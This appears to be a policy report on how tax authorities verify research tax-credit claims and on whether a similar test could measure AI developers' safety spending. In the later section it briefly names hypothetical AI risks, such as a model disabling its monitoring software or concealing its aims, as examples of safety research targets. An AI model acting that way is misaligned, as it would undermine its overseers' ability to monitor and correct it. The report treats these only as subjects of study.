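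The technical advisor can find that all, some or none of the work qualifies, or that it is "unsubstantiated" because the company cannot supply enough evidence to decide. A project fails if it is unsubstantiated or if it was definitely not research, but the agency records which of the two applied. In American court cases, the two are often hard to tell apart. For example, the Tax Court rejected Phoenix Design Group's work on a steam pipe without ruling on whether it was experimentation.

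Most Canadian claims never receive this treatment. The Canada Revenue Agency processed 23,677 claims in the year to March 2026, according to its *Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) tax incentives*. It accepted 90% as filed and 6% after modifications, and denied 4%. Companies claimed C$4.9 billion in credits, and the agency allowed C$4.6 billion.

When the agency accepts work as filed, it "has neither confirmed nor refuted the eligibility of the claimed work", according to the advisors' manual. The advisor has decided not to review the work, perhaps because it looked low-risk, so the 90% does not measure how many claims were correct.

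A company that disagrees with a decision can speak to the reviewers, then to their managers, and then request a second administrative review. Once the agency issues its assessment, the company has 90 days to object formally, and it can later appeal to the Tax Court of Canada. A judge may therefore make the final decision on scientific questions that a scientist decided first.

The agency also offers some large companies a "process review", in which it checks the work and spending while the research is under way. The agency decides which companies to invite, and they must already understand the rules and have a reliable way of approving, documenting and reviewing their research.

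### Approval before the work starts

Since 1 April 2026, Canadian businesses with gross income below C$25 million have been able to ask whether a project qualifies before they begin it. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Innovate with confidence* (2026) describes this optional service. A business can submit up to three projects, and an approval lasts for up to three years.

In Canada, a research and technology advisor reviews the application. New claimants must attend a two- to five-hour meeting, and the advisor may also tour the business. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *After you apply*, the company should be ready to explain what people in the field already know, what is still uncertain in the project, and how its planned experiments or analyses would resolve that uncertainty. The advisor gives a written decision with reasons within eight weeks of a complete application.

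This commits the company to its account of the uncertainty before anyone knows the experiment's result. The poultry company in *George*, which cited the failure of its second vaccine trial as proof of uncertainty, would have had to explain that uncertainty before the trial.

An approved plan is much weaker evidence that the company did the work. An advisor might well have approved a plan by George's to vary the dose of a parasite drug, but only the feed recipes could show whether the company varied it.

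The Canada Revenue Agency can still review what a company spent on an approved project. Its *After you claim* says the agency will finish such reviews within 90 days for refundable claims, half the usual limit, if every project in the claim had approval. A project that differs materially from the approved plan loses this benefit. A company that is refused approval cannot formally object, but it can change its plan and apply again, or do the research anyway and claim afterwards.

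### Australia registers the activities

Australia divides the work between two government bodies. A company registers its research activities every year with AusIndustry, part of the industry department, and then claims the tax benefit from the Australian Taxation Office. The tax office checks whether the spending relates to the registered activities and whether the amount is right.

HMRC's consultation lists Australia, the Netherlands, Norway and 14 other countries as requiring approval from a science ministry or similar agency. But according to the same document, an Australian company registers within ten months after the end of the year in which it did the research. The company assesses its own activities when it registers, and the authorities can examine them later, so registration does not confirm that the work qualifies.

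A company that wants more certainty can apply for an "advance finding" from Industry Innovation and Science Australia, the board responsible for deciding which activities qualify. The finding can cover work in the current year and planned work in the next two. A formal finding on the activities binds the tax office, but registration alone doesn't.

Giving the scientific question to a specialist body has not kept it out of the courts. Moreton Resources ran a pilot project in Queensland to turn underground coal into gas. The board's predecessor found that the activities did not qualify, and a tribunal agreed, partly because the company was applying an existing technology at a new site. In *Moreton Resources v Innovation and Science Australia* (2019), the Full Federal Court held that the tribunal had misread the law, because using known technology at a new site can be research if the company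 is running a genuine experiment whose outcome nobody can know in advance. The court sent the case back for another decision.

The dispute resembles the American arguments over novelty. The experts on coal gasification could say what was already known about the technology, but they could not settle whether Parliament meant to support experiments that apply it somewhere new.

### Germany certifies first

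Germany divides the work most sharply between two offices. The Bescheinigungsstelle Forschungszulage (BSFZ), or research allowance certification office, judges the content of each project, and the tax office deals with the money. A company needs a BSFZ certificate before it can obtain the research allowance, the *Forschungszulage*. HMRC's consultation omits this step and lists Germany as having no prior approval.

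A company can apply for a certificate for a project that is planned, under way or finished, according to a BSFZ flyer. Certification always comes before the tax claim but not necessarily before the research. The application is free.

The office checks whether the project meets the legal definition of research or development. If it does, the certificate is a *Grundlagenbescheid*, a binding ruling on one element of the tax office's decision. FIM-Portal's *Forschungszulage*, an official description of the procedure, says the office sends the certificate directly to the tax office. The company then files its claim, and the tax office checks it and sets the amount.

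A positive certificate also gives the company a legal right to the allowance, as BSFZ's *Steuerliche Forschungsförderung für Unternehmen* (2026) explains. Unlike in a grant competition, a certified project cannot lose to a better one or miss out because the money has run out. The company still has to show what it spent.

According to BFI (2026), an industrial research institute, the allowance is 25% of eligible costs, or 35% for small and medium-sized companies, on up to €12 million of costs a year from 2026. Companies can also add a flat 20% for overheads. For research they contract out, 70% of the price counts, which makes the rates 17.5% and 24.5% of the price. The American rule for contract research also uses a flat percentage.

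Suppose a large company has a certificate for a project that began in 2026 and claims €2 million of wages for it. Adding 20% for overheads makes the eligible cost €2.4 million and the allowance €600,000. If the tax office finds that €500,000 of those wages were for other work, the eligible cost falls to €1.8 million and the allowance to €450,000. The tax office can make this correction without reassessing whether the project was research.

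A certificate settles whether the work was research, but the tax examiner must still determine how much of the money went on it. That is about as hard as before, and may still require understanding the project. If an engineer worked on a certified pump and an ordinary one in the same month, someone must decide which tasks belonged to which. VCI warns companies of a similar problem with equipment. They can claim part of a machine's depreciation, but it may be difficult to prove how much they used the machine for the certified project.

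### Who decides, and what remains open

| Procedure | Who judges the research | When | What is binding | What remains open to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary claim | IRS examiner, sometimes with an engineer | After the claim | Nothing in advance | The research and the costs |
| UK, ordinary claim | HMRC caseworker | After the claim, before or after payment | Nothing in advance | The research and the costs |
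| UK, advance assurance | HMRC | Before the claim | HMRC's answer, if the facts are accurate and the work does not change | Anything the assurance does not cover |
| Canada, ordinary claim | Research and technology advisor | After the claim | Nothing in advance | The research and the costs |
| Canada, pre-claim approval | Research and technology advisor | Before the work | Technical approval of the planned project | The costs and any material change |
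| Australia | Industry Innovation and Science Australia | After registration, or earlier on request | A formal finding, but not registration alone | The costs, and activities without a finding |
| Germany | BSFZ | Before, during or after the work, but before the claim | The certificate | The costs and their link to the project |

### Cost, delay and consistency

The published figures on delay measure different things in each country. HMRC's checks took an average of 246 days in 2023–24, down from 269 the year before. In the year to March 2026, the Canada Revenue Agency finished 92.5% of the refundable claims it selected for service or review within 180 days. Canada appears faster, but its figure covers only refundable claims and includes some that received advice instead of a full review. The agency met a 60-day limit for 95% of the claims it accepted at the first screening.

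German certification takes up to three months, and the tax office then has to process the claim. In December 2025, Tamara Lüdke, a member of Berlin's state parliament, said companies had reported delays in Berlin's handling of claims for 2024 onwards (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, *Umsetzung der steuerlichen Forschungszulage durch die Berliner Finanzverwaltung*, 2025). An early ruling on the science does not help a company's cash flow much if the payment is then delayed.

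Using two offices also creates paperwork. *Forschungszulage optimieren* (2025), a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a system in which companies enter their data only once. Canada avoids some of this paperwork by keeping both reviewers in one agency, and it expects companies to complete an application for pre-claim approval in less than a day.

Early decisions also take up the authorities' time, because they may study projects that a company later abandons or never claims for. HMRC already has more than 500 people working on research relief, up from about 100 in 2020–21, and still considers assurance for everyone impossible. Both HMRC's pilot and Canada's new service are limited to smaller businesses, which gain the most from knowing in advance but make smaller claims.

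Consistency between reviewers is the hardest quality to measure. In 2023–24, HMRC's internal reviewers completed 251 reviews of disputed research decisions, upholding 214, varying 33 and cancelling fewer than five. The reviewers are independent of the officers who made the decisions, but they work for the same authority, and the figures cover only companies that chose to dispute the result. To test consistency directly, an authority would have to give the same project to several reviewers separately and compare their answers.

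## How often are claims wrong, and does checking help?

A tax authority that audits only suspicious claims learns little about the others, so it has to audit some claims at random to find out how often companies claim too much. The UK started doing this with research claims received in 2020–21. HMRC (2023) had previously estimated that 3.6% of that year's relief went to companies that were not entitled to it. After the random audits, it raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion.

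### Five hundred claims picked at random

At the time, the UK had two schemes. The SME scheme gave generous relief to small and medium-sized companies. The research and development expenditure credit (RDEC) was mainly for large companies, although some smaller ones used it too.

For its first "mandatory random enquiry programme", HMRC selected 500 claims by small and medium-sized companies under either scheme for full audits by compliance officers. When 97% of the audits were finished, HMRC calculated the results and scaled them up to all 84,800 claims from such companies.

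HMRC left large businesses out of its sample. It assigns a manager to each of the 2,000 or so largest companies and argued that this already gave it a good understanding of their claims. It estimated their errors from past claims, past checks and how much corporation tax large businesses underpay in general. The 16.7% figure therefore combines results from a sample of smaller companies with an assumption about the largest ones.

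HMRC uses "error and fraud" to cover everything from innocent mistakes to deliberate deception. About half of the claims were wrong at least in part. In a quarter of the claims that officers examined, the company had done no qualifying research, although there was no sign of fraud. In another 19%, the company had done some research but claimed too much for it.

Officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of claims, and those claims made up less than 5% of the money claimed. But they counted a claim as fraud only if they had evidence that the company had deliberately misrepresented its circumstances. A company that had doubts about its claim but trusted its consultant would not count, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

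HMRC uses an invented restaurant to show how such a claim might come about. An agent who knows little about the business persuades the owner that developing recipes is research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief and pays the agent £1,600 of it. A year later, HMRC tells the restaurant that the claim was ineligible and that it must repay the full £4,000 with interest.

However, specialist agents do not explain most of the problem. In the first programme, 25% of the value of claims prepared with an agent was wrong, compared with 24% for other claims. The gap was wider in the second programme, at 28% with an agent and 21% without.

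Errors were much more common in small claims than in large ones:

| Research spending in the claim | Share of value wrong, 2020–21 | Share of value wrong, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Under £10,000 | 78% | 37% |
| £100,000 to £250,000 | 33% | 43% |
| £500,000 to £1 million | 25% | 28% |
| Over £1 million | 13% | 12% |

The error rate for the smallest claims halved in a year, probably more because of the sample than because the companies changed. HMRC divided 500 claims among 11 size bands, so each band contained only a few dozen, and a few unusual claims could change its result. The result for claims above £1 million was steadier. In 2020–21 these claims had the lowest error rate but still accounted for £240 million of wrongly claimed relief, more than any other band.

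First-time claimants had higher error rates than experienced ones in both programmes. In 2021–22, 64% of the value of first claims was wrong, compared with 21% for companies that had claimed before. Accommodation and catering had the highest rate of any sector that year, at 91%, against 15% in manufacturing.

### From 17.6% to 6.4%

HMRC has produced figures for four years from three random programmes. It has also published projections for two later years, most recently in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). New schemes replaced the SME scheme and RDEC for accounting periods starting from April 2024, so the last two rows of the table refer mainly to the new schemes.

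| Year | SME scheme | RDEC | Overall | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1,127 million | First programme |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1,337 million | Second programme |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759 million | Second and third programmes combined |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493 million | Third programme, plus a review of large businesses' claims |
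| 2024–25 | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | £442 million | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% | £475 million | Projection |

Nearly all of the fall in the error rate depends on one sample, although the table suggests a steady improvement over several years. That sample, from the third programme, covered 350 claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024, after HMRC had introduced its additional information form. HMRC's 9.9% figure for 2022–23 is a weighted average of the second programme's error rate, applied to claims filed before the form was introduced, and the third programme's rate, applied to claims filed afterwards.

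The sampling method changed as well. The first two programmes sampled claims that arrived in a given year, regardless of when the research was done. The third sampled only claims that covered accounting periods ending in 2022–23 and arrived in a four-month window. It also included proportionally more large claims.

These samples leave wide margins of error. HMRC's range is 6.8% to 14.1% for 2022–23 and 3.8% to 11.1% for 2023–24. HMRC says the SME scheme's rates in those two years are not statistically different. The scheme's fall from 25.8% in 2021–22 is harder to attribute to chance, because even the top of its range for 2023–24 is only 15.5%.

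An early count of finished audits can also understate how often claims are wrong, because officers may find errors more often in the audits that take longer. By mid-2025, according to HMRC, officers had closed 296 of the third programme's 350 audits and found errors in 88 of them, or 30%. A year later they had closed 334 and found errors in 109, so they had found errors in 21 of the 38 audits closed in that year, or 55%. HMRC had allowed for this by asking its officers to predict how the open cases would end. It was probably right to leave out its fourth programme, in which officers had closed only 61% of cases.

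HMRC's 2023–24 estimate was the first to base the error rate for large businesses on a random sample of claims instead of an assumption. Experienced officers reviewed the paperwork for 106 claims, and the estimated rate rose from 0.8% to 1.3%. Because the method changed, the rise does not necessarily mean that large companies had become less careful.

The projections for 2024–25 and 2025–26 keep the error rate at about 11% for smaller companies and 1.3% for large ones, and apply these rates to the latest pattern of spending, so they contain almost no new information about accuracy. HMRC attributes the lower overall figure of 5.3% to its policies, but it will not have audit results for 2025–26 until about 2029. Its past projections have been both too low and too high. It raised its original figure for 2020–21 more than fourfold, then lowered its projection for 2022–23 from 13.3% to 9.9%.

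### The auditor's qualified opinion

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits HMRC's accounts for Parliament. In July 2026 he again qualified his opinion because of error and fraud in research relief and in Child Benefit, a payment to families. He accepted that the accounts give a true and fair view of what HMRC spent, but objected on "regularity", which means whether the money went where Parliament intended. Relief fails that test if the company was not entitled to it, even if HMRC recorded the payment correctly.

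He has qualified his opinion over research relief every year since 2019–20, when HMRC first published an estimate of the errors. The projected error in research relief is £475 million, which exceeds his £328 million materiality threshold for the 2025–26 accounts as a whole. His report describes the SME scheme's error rate of 11.1% as among the highest in any government spending programme. It also calls the random programme good practice, so he is not criticising how HMRC measures the errors.

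### Did enforcement bring the rate down?

HMRC hired more staff, checked more claims, introduced the new form, and stopped most agents from receiving a client's payment directly, mostly at around the same time. The government also made the SME scheme less generous and RDEC more generous from April 2023. These changes applied to everyone, so there is no unaffected group of companies for comparison.

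Part of the fall in the overall error rate came from a shift in spending between the schemes rather than from more accurate claims. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, the cost of the SME scheme fell from about £4.7 billion to £3.1 billion, while the cost of RDEC, where errors are much rarer, rose from £2.9 billion to £4.6 billion. If each scheme had kept its 2021–22 error rate, this shift alone would have reduced the overall rate from 17.6% to about 13.2%, which is roughly two-fifths of the actual fall to 6.4%.

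The rest of the fall came from lower error rates within each scheme. The cut in SME relief is unlikely to be the cause, because the claims in the third programme covered accounting periods that ended before it took effect, so companies were still claiming at the old, generous rates. The form and the extra checks are better explanations, because both were in place by the time companies filed these claims.

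The types of claims that disappeared support this. The number of SME claims fell by 23%, from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23. HMRC found that the value of claims fell most among companies with less than £20,000 of research spending, and in sectors where it expects little research, such as the arts, hotels and restaurants. In July 2023 HMRC also wrote to about 7,500 care homes to explain the rules and warn them about speculative agents.

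But in the second programme, about half of the claims for less than £20,000 were entirely correct. If small companies stopped claiming because the process had become too slow or unpleasant, some of them gave up relief they were entitled to.

Cooper Parry, an accountancy firm that advises on research tax credit claims, argues in its *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25* that HMRC's checks caught a significant number of valid claimants "in the crossfire" and that companies withdrew many valid claims, so the falling error rates are "open to interpretation". The firm doesn't say how many valid claims companies withdrew.

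Suppose companies make 100 claims of equal size, 20 of them wrong, and stricter checks lead them to drop 15 wrong claims and 10 valid ones. The error rate falls from 20% to 6.7% (5 of 75). If the 10 valid claims had stayed, it would have fallen to 5.9% (5 of 85). Losing valid claims raises the error rate, so it cannot explain why HMRC's rate fell. But the lower rate doesn't show how many valid claims honest companies gave up.

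HMRC does not publish that cost. Its error estimate for research relief counts only overpayments, so it leaves out companies that wrongly lose the relief or never claim it. Its error estimates for personal tax credits, a former benefit for families and low-paid workers, covered both overpayments and underpayments.

The error rate also depends on HMRC's officers correctly judging what counts as research, and companies sometimes challenge those judgements successfully, as in *Get Onbord*. HMRC adds an allowance to its estimate for errors that officers may have missed, but describes no allowance for valid claims that they may have rejected. It had a sample of the audits rechecked in the first two programmes, then stopped because it considered the results good enough.

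Of the checks that HMRC settled in 2023–24, 89% ended in agreement with the company. This suggests that most companies accepted the result, although a company with £4,000 at stake might agree just to avoid paying an adviser to dispute it. HMRC also upheld 207 (44%) of the 475 complaints it decided that year about its handling of research claims. That share was down from 55% the year before, although HMRC's report says it had risen.

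Checking probably reduced the number of wrong claims. HMRC recovered £441 million through its checks in 2023–24, up from £288 million a year earlier, and the drop in claims was concentrated where errors had been common. HMRC could test this better by introducing its next measure for a random half of claimants first, then comparing the two groups' error rates and how many companies with valid research stopped claiming in each.

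### Relabelling ordinary costs

Random audits measure errors after companies have filed their claims. Economists have also looked for signs that companies relabel ordinary costs as research.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a tax cut for companies whose research spending reached a set share of sales. From 2008, companies that qualified as high-technology businesses paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. The required share was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

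A medium-sized company with sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million might spend 3.5 million on research. This is 500,000 yuan short of the threshold of 4% of sales, so the company pays 2.5 million in tax. If it relabelled 500,000 yuan of office costs as research, its total costs and profit would stay the same, but its reported research spending would reach the threshold. Its tax would then fall to 1.5 million if it met the programme's other conditions.

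The researchers found in tax records that unusually many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size. These companies could have done more research to qualify, or they could have relabeled other costs as research. Chinese companies recorded research as part of their administrative expenses, so the researchers also looked at the rest of those expenses. The remaining expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold, as one would expect if companies had relabeled some of them as research.

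The researchers then built a model of how companies choose between doing more research and relabelling other costs as research. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the method can't show which companies relabelled their costs. The results do show that much of the increase was real, though companies also exaggerated how much research they did.

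A threshold makes it unusually tempting to overstate research spending, since the last yuan reported can change the tax on a company's entire profit. The American credit has no such threshold for total spending, and its value rises gradually with each extra dollar. Even so, *Limits of Tax Regulation* (Laplante, Skaife and colleagues, 2019) argues that US companies also classify costs strategically because of the credit. Like the Chinese study, it looks for a pattern across many companies and does not establish that any particular claim was wrong.

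### Why the United States has no comparable rate

The IRS does not appear to publish a research credit error rate based on a random sample of claims. The American evidence comes mostly from audits of claims the IRS had a reason to select and from the few disputes that reached court.

British figures show how misleading selected audits can be. In 2023–24, 77% of HMRC's ordinary checks, which mostly target claims that look risky, led to a correction. Officers found errors in 33% of a random sample of claims filed that winter. Someone who saw only the ordinary checks would have thought wrong claims were more than twice as common as the random sample indicated. The comparison is rough because the random sample overrepresented large claims, which tend to be more accurate. But it suggests that HMRC is fairly good at choosing which claims to check.

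Neither percentage measures money. A claim counts as wrong whether the company overstated its research by 1% or invented all of it, so a third of claims can contain errors even though the overall error rate is 6.4% by value.

Court cases such as *George* and *Little Sandy Coal* are an even more selective sample, because companies and the IRS settle most disputes before trial. Even a complete list of disallowed claims would not show how much of the claimed work was research, since some companies lose only because their records are poor.

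The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, has examined small businesses' claims for the research credit. Problems with those claims could reveal weaknesses in IRS procedures, but they cannot show the error rate for the credit as a whole, because large corporations claim most of the money.

For the same reason, applying Britain's 6.4% to the American credit would be a mistake. The American rate could be lower if large American companies are as accurate as HMRC believes large British ones are. But the two countries define research differently, and the IRS would have to audit a random sample of American claims to find out.

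## Could a similar test identify AI safety spending?

HMRC could estimate how much research relief went to the wrong companies because UK law defines research, which gave its officers a standard to apply to each claim. AI safety spending has no such standard. Developers have published a few figures, but each covers different things, and some come with no explanation of what they include.

### What developers have said

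The best-known figure for AI safety spending is a promise by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, often measured in hours of chip time.

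OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of these people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% at first, with most of the total coming in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team would have had 20,000 of them each year under the first reading and 5,000 under the second. Under the third, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the four years were nearly over.

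OpenAI also did not specify whose work would count. It dedicated the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work outside the Superalignment team. It measured the 20% against the compute it had secured by July 2023. If a developer's compute grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new one. The regular formula for the research credit goes out of date in a similar way because its base comes from the 1980s.

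Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives further details. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as compute for safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the percentage does not represent its whole safety effort.

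Safety's share of compute can differ greatly from its share of spending. Suppose a developer spends $1.6 billion on research compute and $400 million on researchers' pay. If safety work takes 6% of the compute and 15% of the pay, it costs $96 million in compute and $60 million in pay, or 7.8% of the $2 billion total.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is reasonable as a claim about quantity. An evaluator can check from usage records that a team used a million chip-hours, but would need other evidence of what the team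 was trying to achieve.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The percentage matches OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but that pledge was for research rather than for running safeguards. The denominators also differ, since a 20% overhead on a $100 million training run is $20 million, which is 16.7% of the $120 million total.

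Developers have given little information when asked directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, asked them roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. In the replies published in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no staff numbers.

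OpenAI did give figures in its reply to the survey. It said its non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion and planned to invest at least $1 billion of it within 12 months. But the commitment covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", and OpenAI did not say how much would go to each.

A tax examiner usually only has to worry about a company claiming too much, but an AI developer may sometimes want to report less safety spending than it could. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A developer could therefore prefer a broad definition of safety when addressing the public and a narrow one when addressing investors.

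### Counting publications

Outsiders can try to estimate the safety share from what developers publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers as safety, capabilities or other, based on their titles. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic.

Finke warns that the method gives every publication the same weight, although a blog post and a research paper can take very different amounts of work. Readers pointed out that Finke had missed posts that Anthropic puts only on its separate alignment blog, which made Anthropic's share look too low. They also noted that developers rarely publish the research that improves their leading models, which makes the safety share look too high.

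Suppose a developer has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes all of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. Publications can help outsiders check that a safety team exists and produces research, but they are poor evidence of the team's share of the budget.

### Why passing Section 41 is not enough

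An IRS examiner could use the four tests in Section 41 to identify much of an AI developer's research, but the tests would not show which part was for safety. This is because both safety and capability research can involve technical uncertainty and experiments to improve performance or reliability.

One team might compare several training methods to make a model better at chemistry, while another compares several methods to stop the model from explaining how to make nerve gas. Both teams face uncertainty and evaluate alternatives, so both could earn the research tax credit. The examiner has no reason to distinguish between them because the credit is the same for both.

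Section 41 would also exclude some work that many people would call safety research. Running an established safety test on each new model could be excluded as routine quality testing. Research on AI regulation or corporate governance would be excluded as social science. A US developer could not count the work of an alignment team in London, because the credit does not cover research done abroad.

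A team doing basic research on how AI models represent ideas, with no product or safeguard in mind, would also fail the business component test, even if it taught other researchers a lot about controlling AI.

Congress had reasons for putting these limits on a tax credit for domestic industry, but those reasons have little to do with measuring safety. A developer that reported all its qualified research as safety spending would include most of its capability research and leave out some of its safety work.

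### A credit that depends on purpose

US tax law has a research credit that depends on what the research is for. Under Section 45C of the tax code, a drug company can claim 25% of its spending on human trials of an "orphan drug", meaning a drug for a rare disease. The credit covers largely the same types of expenses as Section 41.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also have designated the drug for a particular rare disease, generally one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The company can count only trials for that disease conducted after the designation and before the FDA approves the drug for it.

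The IRS therefore does not have to decide whether a disease is rare or whether the drug might plausibly treat it. It still has to check how much the trials cost and whether they were for the designated disease. Suppose a company spends $10 million testing a drug on patients with a rare disease and $30 million testing it on patients with a common one. Only the $10 million can count toward the credit, which would be $2.5 million.

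A public body could similarly designate AI risks, such as a model disabling its monitoring software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers could then count only work on designated risks. This would stop each developer from setting its own definition, and the body could add new risks as models changed.

Matching work to a purpose would be harder for AI safety than for drugs. The written plan for a drug trial states which disease the patients must have, so an examiner can see what the trial was for. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably has nothing comparable to show its purpose. It could both make the model less likely to act against its operators and make it a better product.

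The test would have to apply to the purpose of each project rather than the developer's general mission. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company gives its public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. If that mission were enough to qualify, Anthropic could count its entire research budget as safety spending.

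### A draft test for safety research

A test for safety research could keep the parts of Section 41 that concern experiments and add a condition about purpose. To count, a project would need:

1. A named risk. Before the work starts, the developer writes down the specific harm it is trying to prevent, detect or measure.
2. An open technical question. The information available to the developer does not already show how to do that.
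3. An identified safeguard or model. The developer states which safeguard it wants to build or improve, or which model it is studying.
4. Mostly safety-directed activity. At least 80% of the project's cost is for work that the developer would not have needed just to make a better product.

The second condition follows the Section 174 test. The third is a looser version of the business component test, since basic research can pass if the developer names the model being studied. The fourth combines the 80% rule with the incremental rule from *Union Carbide*. If a project failed the fourth condition, the developer could apply the test to a smaller part of it, as companies do under the shrinking-back rule.

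Most disputes would probably be about the fourth condition, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done if it cared only about its product. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) avoids this problem by proposing to classify work by its effects, so that any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

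Their rule suits their aim of checking whether developers have slowed down, for which missing capability research is worse than missing some safety research. As a measure of safety spending, though, the rule can give perverse results. Under it, a team that set out to stop a model from deceiving its users, and succeeded in a way that also made the model more useful, would have done no safety research.

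The draft test would let that team count its work if the developer could show that it would not have done the work for the product. This is fairer to the team but easier to abuse, since a developer can always claim that safety was its motive. Dean and Larsen's rule is safer if the figure determines whether a developer has kept an agreement, while the draft test would be more informative in a voluntary report.

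The overlap also affects whether a fixed safety share is a good idea. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. For the fixed shares tested in the model, committing before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

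### Four kinds of work

The table shows how four common activities would do.

| Activity | Named risk | Open technical question | Safeguard or model | Mostly safety-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | If the project concerns a specific harm | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes | For new tests, but not routine repeats | Yes | Yes, unless the tests also help train models |
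| Training from human feedback | For some of the training | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely, for a whole training run |
| Abuse monitoring | Yes | Only while developing a new monitor | Yes | Yes |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A project to detect when a particular model is concealing its aims would pass all four parts of the test. A team studying how the model does arithmetic would have trouble naming a risk, and engineers might use its results to improve the model's arithmetic. Both teams could use the same methods and software, so an examiner could not rely on the word "interpretability" in a project's name to identify safety spending.

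Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack. Devising a reliable new evaluation involves an open question, because a model might fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Repeating a finished evaluation on the next model usually involves no such question, so it is testing rather than research. The repeat may still be the more important safety measure, since it can show that the new model is dangerous. If a developer uses a set of hacking problems to train its models as well as to test them, it has also paid for a capability improvement.

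Training from human feedback is the hardest of the four to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. In 2023, OpenAI described this as one of its current techniques for aligning AI, and the Future of Life Institute's survey cited it as an example of immediate product safety. But the same training can also make a chatbot more helpful and pleasant to use, and so more likely to attract customers.

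Under the draft test, a developer would have to divide up the training. Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent could pass if the developer did not yet know how to do it without making the model refuse ordinary chemistry questions. Teaching it to write friendlier emails would fail because there is no named risk. Section 41 might also exclude the email training, since friendliness is partly a matter of style and taste.

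Monitoring for abuse is clearly for safety, but most of it is an operating cost. Building a classifier to recognise a new kind of fraud can be research, while running it on millions of conversations is not. IT之家 reports that Anthropic left its classifiers out of its 6%, and Dean and Larsen also put them in a separate category. Developers should list them separately in their published figures too. If a developer published only a single total, it could cut research on new safeguards as the cost of running old ones rose, and the total would not reveal the change.

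### One budget, from 4% to 17.5%

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on what it calls research, including $200 million for post-training and $70 million for monitoring. Post-training, which follows a model's initial training, shapes how the model behaves, and here it improves both safety and usefulness. The table shows the developer's safety spending under three definitions.

| Category | Spending | Safety research only | With half of post-training | Everything related to safety |
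|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Dual-purpose post-training | $200 million | $0 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Monitoring | $70 million | $0 | $0 | $70 million |
| Other research | $1,650 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2,000 million | $80 million | $180 million | $350 million |
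| Safety share | | 4% | 9% | 17.5% |

The developer could publish any of these percentages without inventing any spending. An accountant could match every amount to invoices and payroll and still not know which percentage was right. Each additional tenth of the post-training bill counted as safety adds one percentage point, as much as the entire budget for evaluations. Someone checking the claim should therefore spend most of their time on how the developer classified post-training.

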